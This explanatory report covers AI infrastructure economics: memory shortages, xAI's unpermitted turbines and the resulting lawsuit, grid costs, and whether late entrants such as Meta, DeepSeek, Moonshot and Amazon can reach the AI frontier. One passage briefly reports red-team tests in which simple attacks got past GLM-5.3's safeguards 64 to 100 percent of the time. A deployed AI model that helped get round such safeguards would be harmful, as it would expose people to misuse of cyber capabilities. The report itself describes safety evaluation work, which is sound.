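AI companies also reserve parts years before they need them. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five large data center customers and was close to signing five more. In August, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported that memory manufacturers had already completed much of their negotiations over 2027 output. By October they had committed up to 70 percent of their capacity under long-term agreements, according to Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*.

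The market researcher IDC gave a lower figure in December, Faisal (2026) reports in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*. It found that multiyear agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for the two main types of memory. By either estimate, a company that waits to order until its building is ready may find little memory left to buy.

Reserving components early costs money, and it also exposes a company to a fall in market prices. If a company commits to buying $1 billion of memory a year for five years at a fixed price, and the market price halves after two years, it will overpay by $1.5 billion over the remaining three years. According to Rabobank, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of capital spending in 2026 to higher component prices.

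### Costs for neighbors and other customers

The figures so far leave out harm to other people. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI for running 27 gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, without air permits. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, states in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The alleged total rose to more than 5,000 tons as xAI added turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Residents have also sued over noise.

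The dispute is over whether turbines on trailers count as mobile. According to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), Mississippi doesn't require an air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that its turbines were "mobile sources" under the state's air quality plan and allowed the case to continue. The ruling did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

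xAI says local air quality meets or exceeds federal standards, but good air quality across an area doesn't show that the turbines are harmless to the people living closest to them. The company has agreed with the state to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). It told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

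The fines may be too small to discourage this. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). That is less than $4 million a month if the court counts one violation a day, while Anthropic alone pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. An order to shut down the turbines would cost SpaceX far more than the fines.

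Data centers that use the grid can raise other customers' bills. Newkirk and colleagues cite a Virginia legislative report that found new infrastructure for data centers could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill. In the grid operator PJM's region, the price paid to power plants for being available rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day to $333.44 in two years, according to Rabobank. A price cap kept it from rising further.

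SpaceX promises to pay for all the new power infrastructure its data centers need, so that households don't. The promise covers new lines and substations, but not the higher prices that everyone pays when electricity is scarce. On-site generation avoids much of that increase, though it can bring pollution closer to people's homes.

Phone buyers are paying as well. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 16.5 percent more in 2027, at $682, and sales to fall 12.6 percent (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

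### Haste or shortage?

Prices can be high because buyers are in a hurry or because supply is short. Comparing what suppliers charge for different delivery dates would help distinguish these causes. The prices below, for the same piece of equipment, are invented.

| | Delivery in 6 months | Delivery in 24 months | Speed premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | $110 | $100 | $10 |
| During the shortage | $190 | $150 | $40 |

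A hurried buyer pays $80 more than before. The shortage accounts for $50 of that, because even a patient buyer now pays $150 instead of $100. The price of speed itself rose by only the remaining $30.

On-site power comes closest to passing this test. The company gets electricity whether it installs generators or waits for the grid, and the main difference is the date. Researchers could check by comparing regions. If companies pay for generators mainly where grid connections are slow, they are probably paying to open sooner. If they do so just as often where connections are quick, they must have another reason.

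Higher memory prices look more like the result of a general shortage, since phone makers are also paying more even though they aren't racing to open data centers. The prices of rented chips are harder to classify. Google pays about $44 million a year per megawatt, more than four times what Microsoft pays IREN, but the two contracts differ in length, cancellation rights and probably the type of chip.

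AI companies also contribute to the memory shortage by all rushing to build at once. One company may get its memory sooner by paying more, but until manufacturers build new factories, another buyer has to wait and the extra money becomes profit for the manufacturers. Temporary turbines do get electricity to a site sooner, but the company has to pay for more fuel and a second set of machines.

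## Can a latecomer buy its way to the AI frontier?

A company with enough money can rent a large cluster of AI chips that is already running, but it can't rent the experience its researchers need to use them well. If that experience takes time to build, latecomers will have to pay more than the pioneers did or accept worse models.

### What money can't buy quickly

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, distinguished between things a firm can buy and things it has to accumulate. Rivals can buy the same inputs at the same prices, so purchases alone give no lasting advantage. But nobody sells a reputation for quality, customers' trust or a working research organization. They compared these assets to the water in a bathtub. A firm can open the tap at once, but the tub takes time to fill, and some of the water leaks away.

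"Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage" (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) calls the penalty for building know-how quickly "time compression diseconomies". A firm that doubles its rate of research spending for half as long spends the same total but ends up with less know-how. The paper illustrates this with a British lord who tells an American visitor that a perfect lawn needs only good soil, seed, watering and mowing, kept up for five centuries.

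Suppose a firm's know-how grows each year by the square root of its spending in millions of dollars. Each plan below produces 80 units:

| Years taken | Spending per year ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

A latecomer that wants to match an eight-year-old firm within two years pays four times as much. If the position isn't worth that much, the pioneer keeps its lead.

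Dierickx and Cool also described barriers that would hold back even a patient rival. A firm that already knows a lot may find it easier to learn more, which they called asset mass efficiency. One asset can depend on another, as when a firm without a service network hears fewer ideas from customers. And if the leader doesn't know why it succeeds, nobody can copy it. Taking longer avoids time compression diseconomies but not these barriers, so a latecomer's failure doesn't by itself show that it rushed.

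A lead is hard to keep when know-how goes out of date quickly. Suppose the firm in the table loses know-how at a rate of 50 percent a year. Spending $400 million a year then maintains 40 units and $100 million maintains 20, so a rival can hold half the leader's know-how for a quarter of the money. A late start also matters less, because a newcomer that matches the leader's spending reaches 63 percent of the leader's know-how in two years, compared with 18 percent if the rate were 10 percent. Dierickx and Cool concluded that rapid erosion combined with time compression diseconomies makes a lead extremely hard to sustain, unless the leader can renew its know-how more cheaply than its rivals.

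Their paper relies on earlier work by Scherer and Mansfield for evidence that haste is expensive in research, and adds little of its own. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida later found time compression diseconomies in only 12 percent of oil and gas projects, but a firm can buy most of what goes into a gas plant.

### Fast-growing fertility clinics

Medical clinics are a better test, because their skill comes mostly from practice. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) compared how success rates at fertility clinics in the United Kingdom changed as the clinics gained experience. Clinics that gained experience faster learned less from it. The effect was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases, and smaller at those that employed someone to coordinate the specialists.

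Srikanth and colleagues propose that the parts of an organization learn at different rates. In a clinic that expands quickly, the laboratory staff might have mastered their work while the doctors are still adjusting. But clinics chose their own growth rates, so fast-growing ones may have differed in other ways, such as hiring more beginners. The effects of complexity and coordination make uneven learning a more convincing explanation, because if beginners alone slowed learning, the slowdown would not obviously depend on whether a clinic had a coordinator.

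An AI company also combines several specialties, including chip engineering, data preparation and experiment design. If AI companies learn as these clinics did, a company assembled in a year should get less from its chips than an older one.

### xAI

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI began. Two years later, xAI's Grok 4 was among the strongest models available. Epoch AI estimates that the company's two Colossus data center sites had cost about $41 billion by mid-2026.

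Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. An inexperienced company might well use more computing to get the same result, but a single company could also have made poor choices for other reasons.

xAI did not stay in front. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities that October. By then its owner, SpaceX, was renting computing capacity to two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google.

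### Meta's pay offers

Meta was already an established AI developer when it tried to buy its way back to the frontier. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Llama 3.1 405B matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 71 days earlier. But the next generation of Llama went badly enough that Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version.

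In June 2025 Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and began recruiting from its rivals. It offered Andrew Tulloch, a researcher at the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025). Nobody at the startup had accepted an offer by early August, although Tulloch joined Meta later that year. Meta had more success hiring from OpenAI and Apple. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, which a Meta spokesman called false.

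Such offers can make sense even if the best researchers are only slightly better than their colleagues. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory with enough chips for ten large experiments. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a star learns from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to have the same two insights. If a star's judgment makes a $38 billion data center 1 percent more useful, the improvement is worth $380 million.

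A new employee may also know the results of expensive experiments that the new employer has never run. Unlike a chip, these results can be used by both employers at once, so recruiting can bring a follower closer without setting the leader back by the same amount.

But pay offers also make researchers more expensive for every employer, and much of the benefit may go to the researchers. Dierickx and Cool would expect this of anything firms can hire on an open market. A management specialist told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that competing publicly for stars can make existing staff feel undervalued, and that Meta might lose people as a result.

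Meta launched Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, about 16 months after starting the group. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reported Meta's view that the new models could compete at the frontier, and *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) agreed that they had reached it. Meta had also pledged billions of dollars and could build on years of work on Llama, so it is impossible to say how much the new researchers contributed.

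That week Meta also released Muse Spark Open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) called it the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin. Amazon overtook it less than two months later.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon

Chinese companies have come close to the frontier with far less money. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), combined.

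DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1. The R1 figure covers only training, not DeepSeek's other spending, and Epoch AI considers many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated.

Raschka measured how far several open-weight models trailed on the day their developers released the weights:

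| Model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

Amazon is the clearest sign that wealth isn't enough. It announced its first language models in 2023 and has much more money than Moonshot, yet its best open-weight model was nearly three times as far behind the frontier at release as Moonshot's. Amazon may have cared less about having the best model of its own. It builds data centers for Anthropic, so it can profit from a leading model without making one. Amazon's total spending on its own models is not public, so the two companies' costs can't be compared fairly.

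The leaders' ages also count against a simple early-mover advantage. Google researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February, but it still trailed Anthropic's best model. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought years of experience.

### What a gap in months measures

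Raschka's figures compare a follower's score with the leaders' past scores, so they don't show how long the follower will need to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model had not changed. A follower's measured lag is therefore smallest on the day it releases a model.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to AI agents and short coding problems. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and accounts for their difficulty. Raschka's estimate of 95 days, on a third index, falls between the two.

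| Assessment | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 (average) | 4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 |

Gaps are generally longer on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train toward public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

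Followers also trail by more in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that gap for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By contrast, the average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew from about three months in late 2025 to four in 2026. The evidence shows no clear trend.

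A latecomer can take longer to match today's best model than the time since the leaders were at its current level, especially if the leaders are speeding up. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement. The projection for Moonshot alone was 8.6 months. Both projections extrapolate from past trends, so a single unusually good model could make them wrong.

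A follower can also shorten the gap by skipping safety work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor, report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that in simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. But if US companies spend an extra month on safety testing, as scaling01 suggests, release dates understate the gap in ability, because the leaders finished their models earlier than those dates imply.

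### Why following is cheaper

Followers know that a method works before they pay to develop it. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad design but few of the details. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built their own reasoning models within months.

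Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Leaders read followers' papers too, and researchers move in both directions. Even a company that learned all of a rival's new methods on the day of release might need three months to train a model with them, while the rival kept working.

Followers gain more by training on the leaders' outputs, which AI companies loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, though some ability was lost. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 62.1 percent for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent for one with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that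 distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Waiting also makes training cheaper as algorithms and chips improve, by about three-quarters each year on Epoch AI's central estimates. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget could then match the leader's current model after the following waits:

| Saving from distillation | Wait if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year | Wait if they become 6 times as efficient |
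|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 13 months |
| Threefold | 10 months | 7 months |
| Fivefold | 6 months | 4 months |

With a three- to fivefold saving, the waits roughly match the measured gaps, so distillation and falling costs could explain how poorer companies stay so close. The calculation assumes that followers learn new methods immediately and can buy chips as freely as the leaders. US export controls make chips harder for Chinese companies to buy, though these companies may have compensated with better research of their own.

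### Staying at the frontier

Leaders can make distillation harder by keeping their best models private. Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic then offered it only to selected organizations. Limiting access may slow followers, but Zhipu still released a model with strong abilities of the same kind in August.

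Leaders can use their best models to do research, which is a bigger threat to followers. Dierickx and Cool allowed for this exception, in which a leader's existing know-how makes new know-how easier to acquire. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If a leader's best model let it do twice as much useful research with the same chips, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would in effect have only a twentieth. Followers can use open-weight models for research too, so the leader's advantage depends on how much better its private models are.

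The computing gap may also widen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. That could leave Chinese companies short of chips for experiments as well as final training runs.

Leaders with many customers can also train models on feedback from real use, a source of know-how that followers can't buy directly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will come to dominate this area. The feedback would work like the service network in Dierickx and Cool's account, which brings in ideas for better products. A follower might get feedback by offering its model at a low price to attract users, but it receives little from people who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

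### Earning money there

Being close to the frontier doesn't guarantee a profit. The best open-weight model scored only three points below the leading closed model in September 2026 but cost 60 percent as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). If an open-weight model's license allows, other companies can also sell access to it, which limits what its developer can charge.

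Followers also limit how long leaders can profit from a new model. Suppose the model earns an extra $300 million a month until a cheaper rival matches it. A four-month lead is then worth $1.2 billion, and a seven-month lead $2.1 billion. If developing the model early cost an extra $1.5 billion, the company would profit only from the longer lead.

The leader can do better than this if customers stay after a rival catches up, perhaps because they trust the company or have built their systems around its models. It can also move them to a newer model. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A company that reaches the frontier once therefore gains only a few months' advantage and has to keep paying for the next model.
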